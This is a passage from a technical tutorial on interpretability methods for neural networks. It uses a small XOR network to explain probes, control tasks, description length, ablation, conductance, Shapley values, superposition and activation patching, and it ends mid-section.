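*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for giving each word only one label, when a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The control therefore tests only memory, unlike the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity gave the wrong ranking. Its method, which probes a language model through prompts, scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, making it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. Accuracy on random labels depends on the layer as well as the probe, because a layer that makes words easy to recognise also makes their random labels easy to memorise.

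Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points). They do not conclude that the second layer represents grammar better. The first layer is closer to the original words, so its small lead in accuracy may come from easier word recognition. Selectivity works best for choosing between probes on the same layer, and needs more care when the layers differ.

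### Description length

Another way to expose memorisation is to charge the probe for it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that two people both have a layer's activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message, since the sender needs to spend few bits on labels that the probe already predicts. But the receiver needs the probe too, so the total is

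description length = bits for the probe − Σ log2 p(correct label).

The second part is the cross-entropy from the probe's training, measured in bits. If the concept has a simple relation to the activations, a probe that takes few bits to describe is enough, whereas random labels need one that takes many.

Voita and Titov estimate the total in two ways. The variational code charges for the weights directly, with a discount for weights that need little precision. The online code never sends the weights. The sender transmits a first block of labels without a probe, both people train the same probe on that block, and they use it to encode the next block. They retrain as more labels arrive. With K classes, a first block of t labels and a probe p_i trained on everything up to block i, the length is

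t·log2 K − Σ log2 p_i(labels in block i+1).

With the online code, a probe that does well after a few examples gets a shorter code length, so probes that learn quickly score better. The online code is also easier to use than the variational code, because it needs only an ordinary probe trained on growing portions of the data.

At ELMo's lowest layer, which encodes each word without its context, a probe with two hidden layers predicted random labels more accurately than real parts of speech, at 96.3 per cent against 93.7. But the description length, measured with a variational code, was 267 kilobits for the random labels and 163 for the real ones. Accuracy wrongly ranked the random labels above the real ones in eight of the ten probe designs tested at this layer, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten. The ranking of ELMo's upper two layers by accuracy also changed with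 the probe's random seed, while the ranking by description length stayed the same.

Description length doesn't help with two switches, because the four labels take only four bits to send without a probe, and the probe's constants would take more than that. With ten switches, the 1,024 labels of a balanced concept take 1,024 bits. A probe on 20 neurons has 21 constants, which take 210 bits at ten bits each. If that probe predicts every label with near certainty, the message is almost five times shorter. A random labelling would not allow this saving.

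### A property that accompanies the concept

Neither control tasks nor description length can detect a probe that relies on a cue that accompanies the concept in its examples. For instance, a toxicity probe might rely on swear words. Such a cue can give the probe a simple rule that also works on new inputs.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well a probe can detect a concept from such cues alone. They trained a probe for a concept such as "horse", then collected 50 images without a horse in which the probe wrongly detected one. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary images without horses. Averaged over the 148 concepts, the second probes identified the real concept with 74 per cent accuracy, against 81 per cent for the standard probes, although their training data contained no examples of it. The two probes for each concept also had similar directions,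 with an average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet".

Backgrounds, such as the grass under a horse, may not account for all of the 74 per cent. An image that fools a horse detector might show a cow, which shares real features with a horse. But visualisations of the standard probes suggest that backgrounds mattered. The probe for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, and the probe for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the image, possibly to detect sky.

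*Probing the Probes* proposes three measures of what it calls concept alignment, meaning how well a probe captures the intended concept:

- Hard accuracy is accuracy on test images whose backgrounds have been swapped for random ones. Standard probes fell from 83 to 55 per cent, where guessing gives 50.
- The segmentation score is the share of the evidence for the concept that comes from inside the object's outline. For standard probes it was 16 per cent.
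- Augmentation robustness is how little the probe's output changes when someone flips the image, removes its colour, adds noise or replaces the background. Standard probes scored between 0.94 and 0.99 out of 1.

Hard accuracy is the most informative of these, though a pasted background may also cause errors in the network itself, which are then attributed to the probe. The segmentation score is harder to interpret because some objects fill only 1 per cent of the image. Augmentation robustness is the weakest measure because a random direction would also score close to 1. It compares the probe's direction with the direction in which the activations changed, and in a layer with thousands of activations almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular.

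Probes that used the same weights at every position in the image and probes trained to match the object's outline both did better on hard accuracy and segmentation, but the best hard accuracy of any method was only 61 per cent.

When the investigator has labels for several concepts, a simpler check is to test each probe on the other concepts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) did this with two language models. The probes were nearly perfect on their own concepts and at chance on unrelated ones. A probe should score at chance on another concept only if the two concepts are independent. In the XOR network, a perfect probe for "x1 is on" scores 75 per cent on "both are on", because the two labels agree on three of the four inputs.

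### What was decodable before training

If a probe does as well on the raw input as on a layer, the layer did not make the concept easier to decode, as with "x1 is on" in the XOR network. A probe on an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, tests instead whether training made the concept decodable.

A probe can often decode a property that the network did not learn through training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, probed untrained versions of the image classifiers AlexNet and ResNet-50 using pictures of coloured, textured shapes. Colour was perfectly decodable from late layers of both. When the pictures showed large letters made up of small ones, probes on the last convolutional layer of untrained AlexNet identified either letter more than 60 per cent of the time, where chance was 4.3 per cent. Training raised the scores for the property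 the network had to classify, unless they were already perfect, and lowered the scores for the other properties, though these stayed above chance. A property can therefore be decodable from a trained network even though training made it less decodable.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) tested probes for drug-likeness on a network that designs molecules. The probes scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy. Only the trained network could produce good molecules, so the probes missed what training had achieved. By contrast, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) probed a small language model for the coordinates of place names, and by the final layers the probes scored about 25 standard deviations higher on the trained model than on its random copies. The paper recommends reporting how far the trained network exceeds such copies, because a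 probe can beat random guessing by using information that was already in the input.

An untrained network can even make XOR decodable. Take three neurons with arbitrary weights:

- g1 = ReLU(0.5·x1 − 0.3·x2)
- g2 = ReLU(−0.7·x1 + 0.4·x2)
- g3 = ReLU(0.6·x1 + 0.2·x2)

The sum 4·g1 + 4·g2 − g3 is 1.4 when exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise, so a linear probe on these neurons scores 100 per cent for XOR, as it does on the example network. Decoding XOR gets harder with more switches. Hermann and Lampinen also used a five-layer network with 32 on-off inputs. Before training, a concept that needed only a weighted sum was about 75 per cent decodable from its last hidden layer, while an XOR concept was at chance.

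A comparison with an untrained model depends on which parts are untrained. Voita and Titov's random version of ELMo kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. Probes for part of speech scored 95.7 per cent on this version and 97.8 per cent on the first layer of the real model, with variational codes of 273 and 209 kilobits. The real model had the shorter code in almost every task. The exception was the second layer on coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), where the random model had a slightly shorter variational code but not a shorter online code.

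### Simple concepts dominate the activations

Even when a network has learned two concepts equally well, one can be much more prominent inside it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network with 32 on-off inputs to report two things: whether one particular switch was on, and whether an odd number of four other switches were on. It learned both perfectly. They then asked how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each concept explained. This reverses the usual probe, since it predicts the activations from the concept. If ĥ is the predicted activation vector and h̄ the average one, the share explained is

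R² = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖².

The single switch explained far more of the variation in activations than the odd-number concept did. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. Along the top two directions, the inputs formed two clusters defined entirely by the single switch, which wrongly suggested that the network computed nothing else. But when Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along the direction for the odd-number concept, the network's answer for that concept flipped while its answer for the single switch stayed the same.

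The XOR network has the same imbalance. Across the four inputs, "x1 is on" explains 60 per cent of the variance in the hidden layer, "x2 is on" explains 33 per cent, and XOR, the network's only output, explains 7 per cent. x1 explains more than x2 because of h3, which does not affect the output.

The imbalance arises partly because networks learn simple concepts first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the harder concept first, the gap narrowed but did not close. Complex concepts can also be represented in more ways. *Representation biases* (2025) points out that the natural ways to represent a linear concept are all equivalent up to a linear transformation, which is not true of nonlinear concepts. For example, a network can compute XOR as "at least one but not both" or as "only the first or only the second", and these produce different activations. The gap disappeared when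 the harder concept came first in training and the analysis allowed for every pattern of the relevant switches. The bias is also not universal, since ResNets in one experiment represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

The main danger with probes is an unfair comparison between concepts. A concept that explains little of the variance needs large probe weights, and the usual penalty on large weights can lower its score even if the network computes it perfectly. Investigators comparing a simple concept with a complex one should therefore try several penalty strengths. The simple concept may also be decodable without any training of the network. The single switch was at least 98 per cent decodable from an untrained network.

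### What probes can still establish

Probes remain useful when the investigator compares scores using the same kind of probe, training examples and number of neurons. The XOR network's sums before the ReLU and its activations after it can be compared this way, since both consist of three numbers per input. The ReLU raises the number of labellings the probe can fit perfectly from 14 to 16, adding XOR and its opposite. Every labelling therefore scores 100 per cent after the ReLU, but only these two rise from 75 per cent. The random neurons g1, g2 and g3 produce the same rise, so it shows where XOR becomes decodable but not that training was responsible.

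A failed probe can be more informative than a successful one, especially if it could have fitted almost anything else. A linear probe on the inputs can fit every labelling except two, and XOR is one of them, so its failure on XOR shows that the inputs don't present the concept linearly. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on labels that both a simple concept and an XOR concept partly predicted. The simple concept was decodable even if it was useless for the task, but XOR was reliably decodable only when separate tests showed that the network relied on it. Where XOR had faded, a probe with its own hidden layer of 64 neurons, trained on 2,048 examples, could barely do better than a linear one. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that the network uses a concept if the concept is hard to compute. However, *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows that even with every possible input available,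 a probe can decode a variable along a direction that the network does not use.

A linear probe can fail even when a concept has its own direction, so failure is only limited evidence that the direction is missing. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) notes that this can happen under superposition, where a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. It recommends reporting how well the concepts predict the activations alongside the probe's accuracy, much as Lampinen and colleagues did. For the XOR network, that would mean reporting the 7 per cent of variance with the perfect score.

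## Attributing the decision to single neurons

Layer-by-layer probes narrow the search for a decision to one layer, but a layer can have thousands of neurons, so investigators give each neuron a score. Some scores measure how well a probe can decode the concept from the neuron, and others measure how much the network's output depends on the neuron. Even in the XOR network, which has three hidden neurons, different scores rank the neurons differently.

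### Probes on one neuron or a few

A one-neuron probe is just a threshold. It predicts the concept whenever the neuron's activation is above some value, or whenever it is below. A sparse probe can use up to k neurons, and its score is

accuracy(k) = max over sets S of k neurons of (accuracy of the best linear probe on S).

For XOR this is 75 per cent with one neuron, which can be h1 or h2 but not h3. With two neurons it is 100 per cent for h1 and h2 together, and 75 per cent for either pair that includes h3.

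No one can try every set of neurons in a large layer, so researchers usually rank the neurons and take the top k. An obvious ranking uses the size of each neuron's weight in a probe trained on the whole layer, but an accurate probe can give a large weight to a neuron the network ignores. For example, the probe h1 − 5·h2 + 3·h3 with a threshold of 0.5 gives 0, 1, 4 and 0 on the four inputs, so it classifies all of them correctly, yet its weight on h3, which the network ignores, is three times its weight on h1. As *HINT* (2022) points out, using probe weights as scores assumes that neurons are independent, and they generally aren't. Weights also depend on the scale of the activations. Doubling h2's activation and halving its output weight would leave the network's function unchanged, but a probe would need only half the weight on h2.

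Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared three rankings on a multilingual language model with 768 neurons per layer. They tested 156 combinations of language, layer and grammatical attribute, such as singular or plural. One ranking used the weights of a linear probe. Another repeatedly added whichever neuron most helped a probe that assumes bell-shaped activations. The third, their own, used no probe. For an attribute with two values, it ranks each neuron by

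|average activation with the concept − average activation without it|.

Researchers had usually judged a ranking by how well the probe that produced it performed on the top k neurons. Antverg and Belinkov show that this confuses a good ranking with a good probe. In about half the combinations, one probe given a random or even reversed ranking beat another probe given its own best ranking. They also altered the top-ranked neurons to see whether the model's predictions changed. Ranking by the difference in averages, although not the best method for decoding, found neurons that the model used more than those found by the probe-based rankings.

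The same ranking does badly on XOR. Neuron h1 averages 1 whether the pattern is present or absent, so its score is 0, the same as h3's, while h2 scores 0.5. A difference in averages can only find neurons whose activation tends to be higher in one class, but h1 takes its middle value when the pattern is present.

### Ablation and the replacement value

Ablation scores a neuron by what the network loses when some value c replaces its activation:

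score = performance of the network − performance with the activation set to c.

Zero ablation uses c = 0, and mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a dataset. Resampling uses the neuron's activation on a randomly chosen input, and activation patching uses its activation on a deliberately chosen one. The table shows the XOR network's accuracy after each kind of ablation and the average size of the change in its output over the four inputs.

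| replacement | accuracy without h1 (%) | accuracy without h2 (%) | output change, h1 | output change, h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 50 | 75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| mean | 75 | 75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| random input | 68.75 | 68.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With h1 set to 0, the output never exceeds the threshold, so the network always outputs "no". With h2 set to 0, the network is wrong only on (1,1). h1 is therefore the more important neuron under zero ablation. Under mean ablation, h1 and h2 tie on accuracy, but h2 has the larger effect on the output. Ablating h3 changes nothing in any row.

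The ranking changes because each replacement value is more usual for one neuron than for the other. Neuron h2 is 0 on three of the four inputs, while h1 is 0 on only one. Neuron h1 equals its mean of 1 on two inputs, while h2 never equals its mean of 0.25 on a real input.

Even the tie on accuracy depends on the network's threshold of 0.25. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would not change how the intact network classifies the four inputs. With h2 fixed at its mean, however, the outputs are −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and only (0,0) would be classified correctly at the higher threshold. Accuracy would fall to 25 per cent for h2 and stay at 75 per cent for h1. The change in output doesn't depend on the threshold, so it is worth reporting alongside accuracy.

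Researchers disagree about which replacement to use in larger networks. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) describes "zeroing out" neurons but substitutes the mean, because zeros would change the average signal reaching later layers. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) uses zero, because the mean did significantly more damage to image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses the mean, and warns that zeros can produce activations unlike any the network normally has. Zero ablation also failed in one of the image classifiers whose secret labelling rule investigators tried to recover. A ranking is more convincing if it holds under different replacement values.

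### Activation times weight, and activation times gradient

When a neuron feeds directly into the output, its contribution on a given input is simply

contribution = activation × output weight.

For the input (1,1) in the XOR network, the contributions are +2 from h1, −2 from h2 and 0 from h3, which add up to the output, 0. The sign of a contribution shows which class the neuron pushes the output towards. The activation alone can't show this, because a ReLU neuron's activation is never negative. When the output is a plain weighted sum, zero ablation of a neuron removes exactly its contribution.

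Neurons in earlier layers affect the output through other neurons, so they have no single output weight. The usual substitute is the gradient, the rate at which the output F changes as the activation h increases slightly:

score = h × ∂F/∂h.

In the last hidden layer of the XOR network, the gradients are the output weights, so the scores are the same as before. But the formula gives the wrong scores for the switches. At (1,1), a small increase in either switch raises h1 and h2 equally, so the output changes at a rate of 1 − 2 = −1. Each switch therefore scores −1, for a total of −2, although the output is 0 at both (0,0) and (1,1). The gradient describes the function only near (1,1), where h2 is already active.

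A gradient can also be zero at a neuron that matters. Suppose a neuron computes y = 2x and the network outputs y, capped at 1. At x = 1, y is 2, so a small change in y doesn't change the output. The gradient is therefore zero, and so is the neuron's score, even though setting y to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) call this problem saturation and use a similar example to argue for examining the network along a whole path of inputs.

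### Conductance

Their method, conductance, starts from integrated gradients, which divides a change in output among the inputs. The investigator chooses a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from it to the real input x. Input j receives

IG_j = (x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_j dα,

with the gradient taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′). Conductance counts only the part of this that passes through a chosen neuron h:

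Cond(h) = Σ_j (x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h)·(∂h/∂x_j) dα.

*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) shows that the formula for total conductance simplifies to integrating gradients along the path of the neurons' activations. One multiplies the change in h at each small step by the rate at which the output changes with h, then adds up the results over all steps.

As both switches in the XOR network rise together from the baseline (0,0) to the input (1,1), neuron h1 rises steadily from 0 to 2. Each unit of h1 adds 1 to the output, so its conductance is +2. Neuron h2 stays at 0 for the first half of the path and then rises to 1. Each unit of h2 subtracts 2 from the output, so its conductance is −2. The conductance of h3 is 0. Within a layer, conductances always add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input, which here is 0.

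Integrated gradients gives each switch a score of 0 on the same path. The output rises with either switch in the first half of the path and falls equally fast in the second, so the effects cancel. Flipping either switch at (1,1) changes the class, but someone who looked only at these scores might think the switches were irrelevant. The conductances of +2 and −2 show the two opposing effects.

The result depends on the baseline. From (0,1) to (1,1), h1 rises only from 1 to 2, so its conductance is +1, while that of h2 is still −2. The two neurons have equally large effects relative to "both off", but h2 has the larger effect relative to "only x2 on". Neither baseline is more correct, because they measure the effects of different input changes.

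Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on 100 photographs with an image classifier. They scored filters, which are groups of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions in the image. For the filters that each method ranked highest, they correlated the scores with the drop in the top class's logit after ablation. The correlation was 0.92 for activation times gradient, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for activation alone. It was 0.49 for internal influence, which averages the gradient along the path but does not account for whether the neuron's activation changes. In the XOR network, internal influence gives h2 a score of −2 on (0,1), although h2 stays at 0 along the whole path.

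Activation times gradient scored best in this test, but Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that the test favours it, because removing one filter at a time is much like computing a gradient. They therefore also selected filters by each method and trained new classifiers on those filters alone. With five filters, conductance led by 69 per cent accuracy to 57, averaged over four sets of five classes.

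### Shapley values

Ablating one neuron at a time can miss neurons that compensate for each other. Replacing h2 with ten identical copies, each with an output weight of −0.2, would leave the network's function unchanged. Removing one copy would then raise the output on (1,1) to 0.2, which is still below the threshold. Each copy would therefore show no effect on accuracy when ablated alone, although together the copies are as necessary as h2 was.

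Shapley values, which come from game theory, measure a neuron's effect in the company of every possible set of other neurons. Let V(S) be the network's performance when only the neurons in S are working and the rest are ablated. With n neurons, the Shapley value of neuron i is

φ_i = (1/n) Σ_S [V(S with i) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|),

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, |S| is the number of neurons in S, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. This is the same as adding the neurons one by one in every possible order and averaging the improvement when i arrives.

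In the XOR network with zero ablation, accuracy is 50 per cent with no neurons, 75 with h1 alone, 50 with h2 alone and 100 with both. Adding h1 before h2 raises accuracy by 25 points, and adding it after h2 raises it by 50, so h1's Shapley value is the average, 37.5 points. Neuron h2 adds nothing before h1 and 25 points after it, so its value is 12.5, and h3's is 0. The values sum to 50 rather than 100 because the network is still right half the time with every neuron ablated. With mean ablation, h1 and h2 each get 25 points, so Shapley values still depend on the choice of replacement. They handle the ten copies better, giving each about 2 points and h1 about 29.5.

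Ghorbani and Zou show that this formula is the only one that divides up a network's performance while satisfying three conditions. Neurons that never change performance get 0, interchangeable neurons get equal values, and if performance is a sum of several measures, each neuron's value is the sum of its values for those measures. Calculating the values exactly requires testing every subset of neurons. Three neurons have 8 subsets and twenty have about a million, which is manageable for a small classifier, but Inception-v3, the image classifier they studied, has 17,216 filters. They therefore sampled random orders for removing filters, skipped the stages at which too few filters remained for the network to work, and used most of the computation on filters whose place in the top group was still uncertain.

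Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing twenty cut it to 8. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. When Ghorbani and Zou ranked filters by conductance instead, they had to remove twice as many to reduce accuracy to chance. Shapley values are therefore more useful for finding the smallest set of filters to remove, but the comparison favours them because they are themselves averages of the effects of removing filters.

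*HINT* instead applies Shapley values to probes, to find the neurons that help decode a concept. For XOR, scoring each set of neurons by the accuracy of its best linear probe gives 25 points each to h1 and h2 and 0 to h3, which corrects the mistake of the probe with weights 1, −5 and 3. But for the concept "x1 is on", h3 gets 33 of the 50 points, although the network does not use h3.

### Selective neurons and important neurons

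Researchers have often paid most attention to neurons that respond strongly to one class. Morcos and colleagues tested whether these matter more, using the measure

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average on the other classes. It is 0 for a neuron with the same average on every class and 1 for a neuron that is active on only one. In the XOR network, h2 has a selectivity of 1, because it is never active when the pattern is present. The selectivity of h1 is 0, yet zero ablation does more damage to h1.

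In a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, Morcos and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.095) between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from ablating it. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage, mainly in the early layers. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later found that ablating the most selective neurons first in ResNet-50 did less damage than ablating neurons in random order.

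Other results suggest that probe weights have some use, even though nothing guarantees that they reflect importance. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes a study of language networks that ranked neurons by their weights in a probe. Ablating highly ranked neurons harmed part-of-speech labelling more than ablating the same proportion of low-ranked ones.

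The conflict may come partly from how damage is measured. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports that ablating a selective neuron can lower accuracy on some classes and raise it on others, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged, so it is better to measure damage class by class. In the XOR network, zero ablation of h1 ruins every case with the pattern and no others, while zero ablation of h2 ruins one of the two cases without it. Backup neurons are another reason for the conflict, and *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) gives them as an example of why findings about single neurons are hard to extend to whole networks.

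### Why concepts and neurons don't match

In the example network XOR is a distributed concept, because it lies along the direction h1 − 2·h2 and not in one neuron. A neuron can also be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated concepts. Suppose that a layer has two neurons for three concepts A, B and C, each either 0 or 1:

- n1 = ReLU(A + C)
- n2 = ReLU(B + C)

The activations are (1, 0) when only A is present, (0, 1) when only B is present, and (1, 1) when only C is present. As long as no two concepts occur together, a linear probe can decode each of them without error. But n1 responds to both A and C, so no single concept describes it. Setting n1 to 0 erases A and makes C look like B. An attribution score for n1 would combine these effects into one number.

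This arrangement, with more concepts than neurons, is called superposition. It causes interference when concepts occur together. If A and B are both present, the activations are (1, 1), as though C were present. But if the concepts are independent and each occurs in one input in 100, A and B coincide in only one input in 10,000. When concepts are rare, the benefit of representing more of them therefore outweighs the interference.

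In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that networks learn such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained small networks to compress a list of features x into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it as

ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W contains one direction for each feature. With five features, two hidden numbers and features that were usually present, the network kept the two most important features and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from most inputs, it stored all five in directions like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners overlap by 0.31, so a feature with value 1 adds 0.31 to the reconstruction of each neighbour. A bias of −0.31 cancels this, and the ReLU removes the negative overlap with the two corners farther away.

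A low score from a one-neuron probe is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks a concept, and ablating neurons to remove one concept may damage other concepts. When every neuron scores low on its own but a probe on the whole layer does well, it makes more sense to test the probe's direction than single neurons.

### Describing what a neuron detects

After finding an important neuron, investigators usually want to describe what activates it, for example by calling it a "dog neuron". Such a description can be too broad or too narrow. "Dog neuron" is too narrow for a polysemantic neuron that responds to both dogs and cars. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 ways of scoring descriptions and found that most couldn't reliably detect both errors.

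They began with the concept labels that best matched each neuron and damaged them. In one test they removed about half of the positive labels at random, and in the other they added random positive labels until there were about twice as many. A sound metric should give the damaged labels a lower score. Only five metrics passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (IoU), which is

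IoU = inputs with the neuron active and the concept present / inputs with either.

Researchers commonly test a description of a neuron by showing people the inputs that activate it most and asking whether the description fits. This test cannot detect descriptions that are too broad, because it measures only what Oikarinen and colleagues call recall, the share of activating inputs that have the concept. In the XOR network, h2 is active only on (1,1). The description "at least one switch is on" fits that input, so its recall is 1, but its IoU is only 1/3. The correct description, "both switches are on", has a recall of 1 and an IoU of 1.

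Plain accuracy failed both tests. If a neuron rarely activates and a concept rarely occurs, almost any description is correct on the many inputs where neither happens. Oikarinen and colleagues regard their tests as a minimum requirement, and a metric can pass them without measuring the neuron's effect on the output. For h3, the description "x1 is on" gets a perfect score on all five metrics that passed.

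A description can also fit the inputs in the test set by luck, especially if the investigator has tried thousands of candidates. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive a limit on this error. Suppose that the investigator picks the best of K candidate concepts using N random inputs, and judges each by how often it agrees with the neuron. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen concept's true agreement is no more than

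2·√(ln(2K/δ) / (2N))

below that of the best candidate. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 inputs and 95 per cent confidence, this comes to 4.6 percentage points.

However, agreement is the same as accuracy, so the metric with the tightest guarantee in this analysis failed the sanity checks. IoU passed them, but its guarantee depends only on the inputs where the neuron is active or the concept is present, which may be few. For the area under the ROC curve, another popular metric, the same 10,000 inputs guarantee nothing when the concept is present in one input in a thousand.

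Yan and colleagues also offer a way to report several plausible concepts. They resample the test inputs 100 times, choose a concept each time, and collect the most frequent choices until these account for at least 95 of the runs. They can calculate a minimum probability that this set contains the right concept if certain assumptions hold, mainly that this concept is among the candidates and beats every other by a clear margin, which an investigator can't normally check. Their proof also treats the runs as independent, although they all reuse one dataset and would share its peculiarities.

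A small classifier avoids most of these difficulties. Two switches give only four inputs and 16 possible concepts, so an investigator can compare every concept with every neuron without sampling error.

### Small sets of neurons in a language model

Superposition has led many researchers to stop analyzing single neurons in language models. Instead, they often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a larger number of features that they hope are easier to interpret. Arora and colleagues found that a sparse autoencoder may be unnecessary for locating a computation. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are".

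They ranked neurons with a variant of activation times gradient. It replaces each nonlinear step with a linear approximation that is exact for the given input. They then kept the top-ranked neurons as a circuit and mean-ablated the rest. If m is the average logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb,

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated).

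A perfect circuit scores 1. They also calculated completeness, the same fraction with the circuit ablated and everything else left working, which should be 0. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both, and about as many autoencoder features were needed. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse because they used the outputs of a layer's neurons after the next set of weights had mixed them. Circuits made from those mixed outputs were about 100 times larger.

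The sentences were short and followed a few templates, and Arora and colleagues count the same neuron separately at each word position. The result is also compatible with superposition, because a neuron that responds to several concepts can belong to a small circuit if only one of those concepts comes up in the test sentences.

Single neurons can still have large effects. In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked the model questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Scaling the activation of one neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

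Averages like those in the faithfulness score can also give a wrong circuit perfect scores. In the XOR network, suppose the circuit is h2 alone, with h1 fixed at its mean of 1. The outputs become 1, 1, 1 and −1, so the network misclassifies (0,0). But its average logit difference in favour of the correct class is still 0.5, as in the full network, because a larger margin on (1,1) offsets the error. The average is 0 with everything ablated and also with only h2 ablated. The circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, both perfect, even though it leaves out h1. This happens because h1 has the same average in both classes, which is also why the difference in averages and the selectivity measure did not detect it. Checking the predicted class on each input reveals the error.

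## Testing whether the network uses what was found

A probe can decode "x1 is on" from h3 even though the XOR network's output ignores that neuron, because the probe has its own weights. The network's output weights are 1, −2 and 0. If someone changes the activations by δ1, δ2 and δ3, the output changes by

δ1 − 2·δ2,

however accurate the probe was. To find out whether the network uses a concept, an investigator has to change the activations and run the rest of the network.

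### Removing a concept

One approach is to erase the concept from a layer and see what the network can no longer do. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this in four steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept on the layer's activations.
2. Remove the probe's direction from every activation vector h, which leaves h − (v·h)v, where v is the direction scaled to length 1.
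3. Train a new probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat until a probe does barely better than always guessing the most common class.
4. Run the rest of the network on the altered activations and measure its accuracy.

If accuracy doesn't drop, the later layers don't need the concept in linearly decodable form. A drop is harder to interpret, because removing any direction discards information. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of random directions. In a second control, they gave the network the correct labels for the concept and retrained its last step to see whether accuracy recovered.

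In BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, a probe could decode a word's broad part of speech with 92 per cent accuracy. Removing that information cut the model's word-prediction accuracy from 94 to 62 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90 per cent. Another probe could detect whether a word began a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, but removing that concept left word-prediction accuracy at 94 per cent. Across six concepts, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal.

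These figures are for words that were visible in BERT's input. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing phrase beginnings lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with about 0.3 for random directions. A drop in accuracy can also be misleading when a concept takes up most of a layer. Removing the grammatical relations between words reduced accuracy to 7 per cent, but this meant removing 738 of the layer's 768 directions, and removing 738 random directions reduced accuracy to 12 per cent.

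*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that removing random directions did more damage than the original removal procedure in two of three cases. It recommends starting with mean projection, which removes only the direction between the average activation with the concept and the average without it.

In the XOR network, the average hidden vector is (1.5, 0.5, 1) when x1 is on and (0.5, 0, 0) when it is off, so mean projection removes their difference, the direction (1, 0.5, 1). A probe fitted to what remains decodes x1 only at chance. The output stays the same on all four inputs because the removed direction contributes 1 − 2·0.5 = 0 to it, so the output layer does not need x1.

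For XOR itself, the average activations with and without the pattern differ only in h2. Removing the direction between them is the same as zero-ablating h2, so accuracy falls to 75 per cent. But removing one of the three neurons at random also lowers accuracy to 75 per cent on average, so the random control is useless in such a narrow layer. This method also can't show that the network uses the switches to compute XOR, because the average input is (0.5, 0.5) with or without the pattern, so there is no direction to remove.

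### Copying activations between runs

In activation patching, the investigator saves an activation from the network's run on a source input, then swaps it in for the corresponding activation during a run on a base input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a language model completing "The Colosseum is in". If the model answers "Paris" after receiving an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in", that activation probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

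The table shows the XOR network's output and class after each possible patch of one hidden neuron between (1,0) and (1,1).

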